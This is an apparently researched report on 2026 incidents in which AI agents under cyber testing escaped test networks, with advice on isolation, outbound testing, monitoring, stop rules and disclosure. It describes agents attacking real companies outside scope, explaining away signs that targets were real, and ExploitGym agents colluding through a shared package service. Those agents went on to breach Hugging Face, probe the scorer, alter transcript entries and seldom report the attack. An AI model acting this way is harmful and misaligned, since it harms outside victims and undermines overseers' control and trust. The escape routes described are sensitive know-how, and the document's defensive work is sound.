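Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar. According to OpenAI (2026), the models broke into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target, then found login details and used them to operate the site. By early August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

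Meta confirmed its case to Fortune (2026) that month. Its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The News reported that a spokesperson for Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Mann identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and cited an unnamed source who said it had also changed the company's internal systems.

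Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this only after a newspaper report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published before Google's case became public, traces the other three companies' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each incident had a different fictional scenario. The incidents had an open connection in common, so withdrawing one badly named scenario would leave the connection open in the others.

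### How a fictional name led to a real company

One scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular made up a name for the company without realising that it matched a real domain. The instructions gave the model this name and the internal addresses where it should look for the target.

In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company, found a live website with almost the same name, and attacked that instead.

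A better name for the fictional company would have prevented this mistake, but it wouldn't have made the environment safe. Only one of the three companies in Google's case shared that name. Hindustan Times reports that Gemini reached the other two after searching the web for the name and finding other companies' login details in public repositories. If the internet connection had been closed, Gemini couldn't have reached any of the three.

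### How the models explained away the evidence

An agent may carry on after noticing that its target is real, as the Claude models mostly did. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's claim that Gemini stopped in all three cases, although by then it had already broken in.

The models' prompts had described the environment as a simulation with no Internet access. Designers also deliberately make ranges realistic, so a convincing website doesn't prove that a target is real. In July, Anthropic therefore judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later retracted its claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims on the models' written reasoning.

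Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real Internet. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of the output. It treated the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

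The internal research model investigated at length whether its surroundings were real and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire Internet. It stopped much later, when it recognised a company's name. Anthropic replayed the run from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the company it had broken into was probably lucky that the model stopped when it did.

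Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the website was real but assumed the exercise covered it because the network could reach it. In replays, the model went on to use the site about two-thirds of the time, and adding a record of the company's long-standing registration barely changed that. A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining use was reading rather than attacking. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

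These results suggest that a team can't rely on the agent to report an open connection, but like the replays of the AISI incident, they don't show how often a fresh run would go wrong.

### Choosing names and addresses that belong to nobody else

Before building the network, a team can choose to use only reserved domain names and private IP addresses, so that the scenario doesn't point the agent at anyone outside. Internet standards reserve the endings .test, .example and .invalid, so nobody can register a public website under them. The standards also set aside some IP addresses for private networks, and the public Internet doesn't carry traffic to those addresses.

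Reserved names look artificial, however, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The team can instead register a more realistic domain and leave it empty. Trying to register a domain also checks whether somebody else already owns it, because the registrar will refuse if they do.

Irregular says it normally checks whether a fictional name is in use but missed this one through human oversight. It also says that the domain wasn't widely known and that new domains appear all the time. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes. Irregular now proposes repeating the check before each run, which directly addresses only domains registered after the scenario is written. If the team owns the domain, none of the three causes can lead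 to a collision on it.

The team should check addresses with the same care. The internal research model's target had a cloud address among those of other customers, so the model found their systems as soon as it looked at nearby addresses. The team should also check every package, account and website that the scenario's documents mention. The document that prompted Mythos 5's attack named a package that didn't exist on the real public registry. The testbed could have included its own registry with a harmless package of that name.

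### Testing every machine for a way out

Names only reduce the damage from an open connection. To check for one, a tester has to try to connect to the outside from every machine on the test network. Testing only the agent's machine would have caught the fault in Opus 4.7's environment but could easily have missed the others. The internal research model and the early Opus 4.6 got out through their targets, and Mythos 5 used login details it found during the task.

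To check the miniature testbed, the researchers could set up a small server on the Internet that records every connection it receives. A script on each of the four machines would look up an outside name, then try to contact the server by name and by IP address. It should try several kinds of traffic, because a rule that blocks web requests may let other traffic through. It should also repeat the attempts with every password the researchers have planted.

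The team should first run the script from an ordinary computer with Internet access to confirm that the server records the attempt. The server's log is better evidence than an error message on the test machine, because a request can leave the testbed even when the firewall blocks the reply.

A script like this finds open connections but not flaws that a clever agent could exploit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside evaluators to have the model under test look for weaknesses in its own sandbox. The model studies the configuration and then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely and run it without Internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox.

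An escape test is a dangerous experiment, so the script should run first and any openings it finds should be closed before the model starts. But the test can find problems that people miss. OpenAI used its strongest models to test its own containment, and *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the Internet among the findings. A failed escape is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it only shows that a particular model couldn't get out in the time it had.

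### Comparing the prompt with the facts

Once the network has passed its tests, somebody should mark every factual claim in the agent's prompt, such as where the target is or whether the Internet is reachable, and check that a test confirms each one. In the Irregular cases, the outbound test would have shown that the prompt's statement about Internet access was false.

Anthropic now advises evaluators to write limits as instructions instead of descriptions. If the connection turns out to be open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the agent a reason to think that any website it reaches is simulated.

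Stating the scope in the prompt probably helps less during a long run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before one of Mythos 5's harmful actions, the model stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The real run took nearly 1,900 actions. A limit in the original prompt might work better than one added after the model has started an attack, but these results don't justify relying on it.

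The prompt also implies that the agent can complete the task. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it an address that another machine was using. It tried to give up, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

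A target can pass every check at the start and disappear a day later. The harness should test regularly that the target still responds, and end the run if it doesn't. Before the first run, the team should also check that the command for giving up works. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit, the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. These precautions are easy, and they avoid continuing a run that can no longer produce a useful score.

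### Repeating the checks and recording the results

Changing the settings of a test network can open it, so one that was closed last week may be open today. Irregular varied the settings between experiments, and typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation involving thousands of simulations. Each change could remove a firewall rule, much as a new configuration file can silently remove Inspect's default network block.

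Anthropic asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation. An automated test could run before every attempt and keep the agent from starting if the test fails. A person needs longer to check names and read the prompt, so a team might repeat those steps only when the scenario, model or network changes.

A repair counts as a change too. At another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, agents given an impossible task probed the live website of Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. According to the AI Incident Database, the agents reached the site again in a later, unapproved test after getting round a measure that redirected the site's name. Testing outbound connections to the site's IP address as well as its name might have exposed the weakness.

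The result of each check should go into a record for that run. In a commentary, SC Media suggests recording the version of the environment, the network policy in force, the list of targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether customers shared any infrastructure. The record should also include the result of the outbound test, because a settings file shows only how the network was meant to behave.

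After missing the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Automatic filters selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found no further incidents of similar severity, but with a reliable record of network access for each run, Anthropic would have known where to look from the start.

### What a clean record can prove

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Evaluators run many tests, so a small risk per run can add up to a substantial one. If every run carried this risk independently, the chance of at least one intrusion in 10,000 runs would be 1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000, or about 35%.

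The runs weren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. A configuration mistake affects every run in the same environment, and an unlucky name affects every run of the same scenario. Four of the six runs shared both. Counting the three incidents instead of the six runs lowers the estimated chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs from 35% to about 19%. Runs can also influence one another through the outside world. Opus 4.7 found accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

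The average of 4 per 100,000 also conceals large differences between environments, and might not describe any real one. This kind of failure can't happen in an environment with no way out. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. If 5,000 did, the rate among those would be 120 per 100,000, and another 10,000 runs under the same conditions would almost certainly include an intrusion.

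According to Irregular, these incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A team that tests its range with a few short runs is therefore very unlikely to see one.

Even a long period without incidents is limited evidence that a test network is closed. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 will lead to an intrusion, a team would need about 300,000 independent runs without one. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing no intrusions in *n* runs would be (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 runs. Anthropic's review covered less than half that number, so even if it had found no intrusions, it could only have supported a claim of fewer than 1 in 47,000.

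The claim would also require a search that finds every intrusion, and Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant transcripts. Switching to a new model would weaken the evidence further, because the old runs don't show what the new model would do. Testing the connection directly avoids most of these problems. If a machine can reach the Internet, a good outbound test will usually show it on the first attempt, whatever the agent would have done.

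### Who answers for the environment

When an AI company hires an evaluator, each can assume the other has checked the network. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Irregular sometimes deliberately provides controlled Internet access, because real attackers have Internet access. The two companies could therefore disagree about whether the same environment was set up correctly, unless they had written down which kind of access they wanted.

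The evaluator should be responsible for building the network and running the checks, because it controls the machines. The AI company remains responsible for its own decisions, such as supplying a model without its usual filters or, as Anthropic did, writing the prompt. Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, took a similar view in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Although Meta had blamed Irregular for the error, she questioned Meta's own containment and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

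The AI company should approve the network policy in writing and see the results of the outbound test before the first run. An evaluator usually needs access to a model on the company's servers, so the company can easily enforce this by withholding access until the results arrive.

Letting AI companies check that the test network is closed doesn't let them choose the tasks or change the scores, so evaluators have little reason to object that it threatens their independence. The check does take time, which is a problem when the whole evaluation has to finish in two or three days, but an automated test should add only minutes.

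Contracts should also cover faults found later. Most require an evaluator to notify a customer about problems in that customer's own test. SC Media proposes that the evaluator should also tell a customer about any serious fault in infrastructure its runs used, even if the evaluator found the fault during somebody else's test. The customer should also be able to ask which of its past runs used the faulty configuration. Large AI companies can probably get this information anyway, but smaller customers may need it in the contract.

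OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, decides on Internet access and sets conditions for stopping. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, says in BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* that Google worked with Irregular on changes to its testing process.

### What Irregular and Anthropic repaired

Irregular switched off the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It is expanding human review of what models do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans a clearer process for agreeing each exercise's set-up with the customer, which addresses the misunderstanding more directly than the extra review does.

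Anthropic admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and kept using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. It also added a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect.

A review of Anthropic's own recent evaluations found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, although none led to an intrusion into outside systems. Teams that run their own tests therefore need the same checks as teams that hire an evaluator.

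Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators block Internet access by default, except for the connection to the model. The key for that connection has to stay outside the environment, where the agent can't take it.

Anthropic also added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests, in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. In this simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to the real Internet, but even 30% is far too high to justify skipping the outbound test when using a newer model.

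## Watching the runs and stopping them

An outbound test only shows that a network was closed when the run began. Agents can open it later by finding an unknown flaw or by using a permitted service in an unexpected way. The team therefore has to watch each run, and whoever is watching has to be able to stop it.

### What to watch

In the miniature testbed, the researchers can watch the network, the machines, the user accounts and the agent. The host's firewall logs traffic, including the attempts it blocks. The hypervisor can show changes on each machine, such as a program that gains administrator rights. Account records show new users, as well as passwords that appear on the wrong machine. The harness records the agent's commands and, with many models, the reasoning the model writes before each one.

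A team needs more than one of these records. The firewall log may show that the agent's machine contacted a permitted service hundreds of times, but not why. The transcript usually shows why, but it can be far too long for a person to read and, like the Toronto worm's logs, may be vulnerable to tampering. Machine and account records often show nothing until the agent has gained access it shouldn't have.

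To stop a run, researchers have to cut off the harness's access to the model and also pause the virtual machines from the host, because any programs the agent has started will keep running without the model. Pausing the machines is better than deleting them, since their memory and files may explain what happened.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs in May and investigated the agents' activity twice before the intrusion. The case shows that a team can receive alerts, understand much of what they mean and still let the runs continue.

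### The package service that the runs shared

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a software flaw and must build a working attack that retrieves a flag. Most of the agents in the incident used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters that block dangerous cyber requests were off.

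Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct Internet connection, and the agents were supposed to work separately. But the sandboxes could all reach the same package service, which OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software. Sharing this service connected the runs to one another, and because the service could fetch packages from the Internet, it also connected them to the outside world.

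The boundary between runs was weak from the start. According to OpenAI, the agents first exchanged messages through the service using login details they had been given, without exploiting any flaw, but they needed to exploit flaws in the service to reach the Internet. A test that only tried to connect directly from each sandbox would probably have missed this, because the route ran through a service the agents were allowed to use.

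### May: messages between separate runs

On 12 May, during training, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the package service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, gradually turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the Internet.

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents had gone online without permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know about the message board or its significance.

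In May, some people at OpenAI knew that supposedly separate agents were communicating and that the block on Internet access had failed. To stop this, OpenAI would have had to pause the affected training runs until each had its own package service or none. The company hasn't said how disruptive that would have been. It would have delayed research, but the models in those runs weren't intended for release.

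Because the runs continued, training also reinforced unwanted behaviour in the model. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the runs that produced the research model. Some completed their tasks this way and received a reward, which made them more likely to probe again. OpenAI wiped the message board in July, but this did not undo what the model had learned.

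### 27 June: the run continues after an alert

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep inside OpenAI's research environment. A port sweep tries many network connections to find out which machines and services respond. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

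Stopping would probably have been least disruptive at this point. The responders had identified the evaluation responsible, and OpenAI could have run it again later. They apparently didn't know that the agents already controlled the package service, which a later investigation discovered on 5 July. But they did know that the agents had crossed the boundary between runs and were exploring systems that weren't their targets, which would have met any sensible stopping condition.

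OpenAI hasn't explained the advice. One plausible reason is that port sweeps are normal in a hacking test, so the alert may have looked like evidence that the agents were doing their job. The responders needed a written scope listing the machines an agent could sweep, so that they could judge the alert by its target instead of by how aggressive it looked.

### 4 to 7 July: an outage and a restart

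Late on 4 July, the package service stopped working under the agents' heavy traffic. An alert on 5 July led responders to an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' login details. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the known route to administrator control and removed the shared login details from new runs. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

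Stopping at this point caused almost no further disruption, because the outage had already interrupted the work, but staying stopped would have delayed the results. The leaders knew that agents had taken over a service that many runs depended on, but they didn't know about the messages or the Internet access in May. They may have seen the takeover as a break-in that had a known cause and had already been fixed.

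The repair fixed one flaw but left the design unchanged, so the runs still shared a service that could reach the Internet. Before approving the restart, somebody should have asked whether agents could use the rebuilt service to reach the Internet or one another in another way. OpenAI could have tested this by letting a few agents try under close supervision.

### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restart and that many ran for several days. The earliest transcripts the investigators reviewed begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were on the Internet by 00:06, about three hours later, and had a new message board by the evening of 8 July.

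On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that ran its sandbox and tried to reach the Internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. The blocked attempt was a clear warning, since the agent should never have controlled that machine. But OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between the restart and 19 July.

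On 10 July, an agent found publicly exposed login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. Agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July and ran their own commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Altogether, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

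Stopping ExploitGym during these days would have wasted more work than it would have in June, because many long runs were under way. It would also have limited the damage to Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had connected the agents' activity with an outside attack, and no published account suggests that anyone there considered stopping the runs.

A large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all 11 that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR doesn't know why they stopped, but thinks some outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI's staff played no deliberate part in ending the attack.

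### 19 and 20 July: recognition

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual account activity involving the package service. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool's sensors, and had broken out of a container and taken over its host machine. The agents read the secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert, so a delay of only an hour would have led to much less damage.

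On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Nine days after the intrusion began, the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Finding every copy of the research model took even longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version running. To stop everything quickly, a team needs an up-to-date list of what is running and where.

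By then, stopping had become expensive because OpenAI had to pause much of the research-cluster work that let advanced models run code or use online tools. It later paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, partly because of the incident and partly because a coming model might be unusually good at hacking. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside experts who estimated that the computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

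Suppose stopping the run on 27 June would have wasted $20,000. The stop would still have been worthwhile, using the lowest estimate of the incident's cost, if it had more than a 1 in 200 chance of preventing the incident. The $20,000 is invented, but the real figure could be many times higher without changing the conclusion, because the calculation leaves out the training pause and all the harm to Hugging Face.

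### Why unsolvable tasks are a containment risk

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

If a task can't be solved inside the sandbox, every remaining approach is either useless or out of scope, and a persistent agent may keep trying them until its budget runs out. The agent that started the main message board had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to use could never reveal the flag, and then asked other agents for ideas.

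Part of the difference probably comes from time, since agents with solvable tasks finish and stop while agents with impossible tasks keep running. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when allowed to reason for longer. But this doesn't make impossible tasks any safer, because the agents keep running precisely because they can't solve them.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. METR cites an estimate from the ExploitGym team that about 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. The gap may exist because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model that got the flag some other way could still get credit.

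Impossible tasks are also easy to create by accident. The note of 12 May came from an agent that needed a file it could not get, and OpenAI says it never meant to set impossible tasks. In large training runs, a broken tool or missing file can make a good task impossible without anybody noticing.

Tasks that no model has solved are often the ones that best distinguish a new model from older ones. It is better to have a person solve each task before adding it to the test than to remove all the tasks that models haven't solved. If nobody can solve a task, the team can still use it with a shorter time limit and stricter isolation, and let the agent report that it found no solution. Anthropic's replays suggest that a working way to quit can help a great deal, although a model trained to be highly persistent may not use it.

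### What METR and Redwood Research found

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved used the research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents attacked because they were trying to cheat by finding solutions, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag without solving a task, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject the flag. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not check transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed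 without attacking anyone.

METR's evidence on motive comes from an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysis classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives often overlapped. The difference still matters for monitoring, because a system that looks only for copied answers could miss an agent studying the scorer.

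The reports also disagree about whether the agents falsified their transcripts. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers or monitors read. In about 7% of the transcripts, METR found entries that didn't match what had happened. These entries were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler changes. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the cases METR found.

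The agents showed little interest in hiding their written reasoning, which often made the problem plain. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But METR found no agent that tried to tell a human about the attack, and only three to six that considered it. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning could have found many warnings, but the agents can't be relied on to report an attack themselves.

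### What the review left out

OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI didn't ask the investigators to examine the May events, the 19 July takeover of its own systems or how training had produced the behaviour. It also didn't ask them to judge its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

The review therefore didn't examine the decisions that matter most for stopping a run. OpenAI's own account is the main evidence for why the evaluation continued on 27 June and restarted on 7 July, but it gives few reasons for either decision.

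The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models in the incident. They found mistakes in its work and can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says that, apart from the cases the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get. METR favours broader inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned repairs would work. METR says such an inquiry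 could take weeks or months, so a short review can still usefully establish the basic facts first.

### Who may stop a run, and how fast

On 27 June, the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run, but it would be safer to require a reason to continue. Anyone watching should be able to pause a run without asking permission, because most pauses are easy to undo. A named person who doesn't depend on the results should approve any restart, after seeing evidence that the boundary now holds.

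That person also needs the full history. If OpenAI had kept one list of unexpected agent behaviour, the people who investigated the July outage could have found the May sightings. An entry can be a single sentence with the date and the name of the run. Whoever writes it doesn't need to know whether the behaviour is a safety problem, a security problem or an ordinary bug.

The team can avoid most false alarms by basing the rule for pausing a run on where an action happens. Hacking agents set off alarms constantly, so pausing at every alarm would interrupt every long run. Scans of the agent's targets, however noisy, should not pause the run. But a scan of the laboratory's own network, a message between separate runs or a new administrator on a shared service should, because none of these should occur in a properly working test.

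The time limit should depend on how fast the agents can do damage. At Hugging Face, they gained extensive access in half a day, so a daily log review would have been too slow. Inside OpenAI on 19 July, serious damage followed the alert within three hours. If a team can't have someone on call overnight, it should run the agents only during working hours or have the system pause them when nobody answers an alert.

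### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI has removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now requires agents' high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate network controls on the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. An agent that takes over a machine or a supporting service shouldn't be able to loosen those controls. High-risk runs can get stored web content through a restricted service, but technical controls block direct and indirect Internet access.

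This is a better fix for the failed boundary than the early July repair, because it is designed on the assumption that agents will find another unknown flaw. The remaining services still need attention, because runs that can write to the same service may be able to communicate through it even when nothing can reach the Internet.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring had focused on the work the company considered riskiest and hadn't covered every run that used tools. The new system covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors first examine the model's internal activity, then pass possible problems to more powerful AI systems, which study the agent's actions and any available reasoning.

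OpenAI's system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been broken, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together, the two limits allow about an hour between detection and a pause, assuming everyone responds and the shutdown works.

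The most important change is that staff must now justify continuing a run. The rule applies to the most serious alerts from the new monitoring system, but the alert on 27 June came from a separate security tool. If the rule had covered that alert, the responders would have had to pause the run, because the alert was real. OpenAI should apply the rule to alerts from both, since an agent can break a boundary without the monitor flagging its reasoning.

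In August, OpenAI was still developing tools that could stop evaluations across the company by task, type of agent or type of work. It was also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged about it didn't respond. These tools would have helped on 19 July and in the search for copies of the research model. UK AISI and Anthropic have added monitoring that can block an agent's action before it takes effect.

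The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. A small laboratory may not have that much to spare, but it can watch fewer runs at once and put simple alarms on the boundaries.

Safeguards-off testing can keep some oversight, because a monitor that blocks only out-of-scope actions would still leave the agent free to attack its targets. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the review system it offers users of its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

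OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But nobody outside the company has tested the claim, and OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the system's designers hadn't seen.

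Even if the claim is true, the page might have come late. The agents reached the Internet about three days before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, so a page one day before that could have left them online for two days. The security team would also have had to act on it. In June, two weeks before the intrusion, people at OpenAI received an alert, correctly traced it to the agents, and let the run continue.

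## Telling those affected

On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found that agents had used a previously unknown flaw to take over the company's package service. The next day, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably behind the break-in there, and on 21 July it told the public.

JFrog needed enough technical detail to repair its product. Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had taken and which passwords to change. Everybody else needed a warning that AI agents can now carry out such attacks, a problem that no single company can patch. A team that has sent one of these messages may not realize that the other two are still needed. A victim won't learn from a product repair that somebody has copied its data, and readers of a general warning can't tell whether they are victims themselves.

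### Reporting a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, the researchers first confirm that the flaw is real. They then send a private report to whoever maintains the software, with the affected version, the steps to reproduce the problem and the date they intend to publish. The maintainer confirms the flaw and releases a fix, usually with a CVE identifier so that users can check whether they have the faulty version. The researchers then publish the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, they normally publish anyway, so that users can at least switch off the affected feature. The prospect of publication also discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report.

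Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known deadline, which is 90 days. If the maintainer releases a repair in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing technical details so that users can install it. It can allow 14 extra days when a repair is nearly ready. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline falls to seven days. The CERT Coordination Center normally sets a 45-day deadline.

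A team whose agent has used a flaw against outsiders should probably treat the flaw as one that attackers are already exploiting, even though the agent may have had no criminal purpose. An attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw.

One report may not be enough either. Two days after OpenAI's report to JFrog, agents began using another previously unknown flaw in the same product. OpenAI reported that flaw and others, and helped JFrog reproduce the problems and test the repairs. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the product only as third-party software that stores packages. A week later, it identified the product as Artifactory. Briefly withholding a product's name can protect other companies that run it while they wait for a repair.

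Benchmarks need a stricter rule. Anyone can download AgentCyberRange, so Liu and colleagues reported previously unknown flaws before including them in the benchmark. That rule can't cover flaws that agents discover during a run, like the one in ComfyUI. Somebody has to look for those flaws in the results and report them before the team publishes any transcript that contains them.

### When AI systems find the flaws

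AI systems can now find flaws faster than people can check and repair them. In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for flaws that its systems find in other people's software. The policy set no fixed deadline by default, because the company expected AI to find more flaws, including complicated ones that take longer to repair.

Project Zero kept its 90-day disclosure deadline but began a trial in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publicly names the affected product and the date the deadline expires, without giving technical details. This mainly helps companies that build the affected software into their own products, since they often hear about fixes late.

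Maintainers have had to deal with many useless reports as well as real ones. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for flaw reports at the end of January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions, many of them written with AI. A few months earlier, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had praised a batch of AI-assisted reports that led to dozens of fixes, so his objection was to reports that nobody had checked.

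Valid reports can also overwhelm maintainers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws the model had found. Anthropic was having people check the reports before sending them, which avoids wasting maintainers' time but slows the process further.

A 90-day deadline works well when a company could repair a flaw but would rather not, but it does little to help a volunteer who has received 200 valid reports at once. Extending the deadline has become riskier, because someone else's model may find the flaw in the meantime. Researchers can ease this problem by sending the most serious flaws first, proposing a repair with each report and agreeing with the maintainer on how many to send at a time.

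### Warning of a threat that has no patch

Guan and colleagues point out that patching can stop a conventional worm like WannaCry, but that an AI-driven worm can look for another way in. The Toronto team therefore could not just warn one vendor and wait for a fix.

Before releasing the paper, the team briefed several unnamed Canadian government bodies on the threat and the paper's results. The team says these conversations influenced its containment strategy, its review of the paper before publication, its plans for sharing the code and its decisions about what to publish. It is harder to tell whether they influenced the government.

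A government can do several things that a software vendor can't. It can advise hospitals and utilities to divide their networks and watch for the regular traces the worm left. It can plan how to find and disconnect captured GPU machines, which the worm needs to run its model. When it writes AI policy, it can also stop assuming that small models are harmless.

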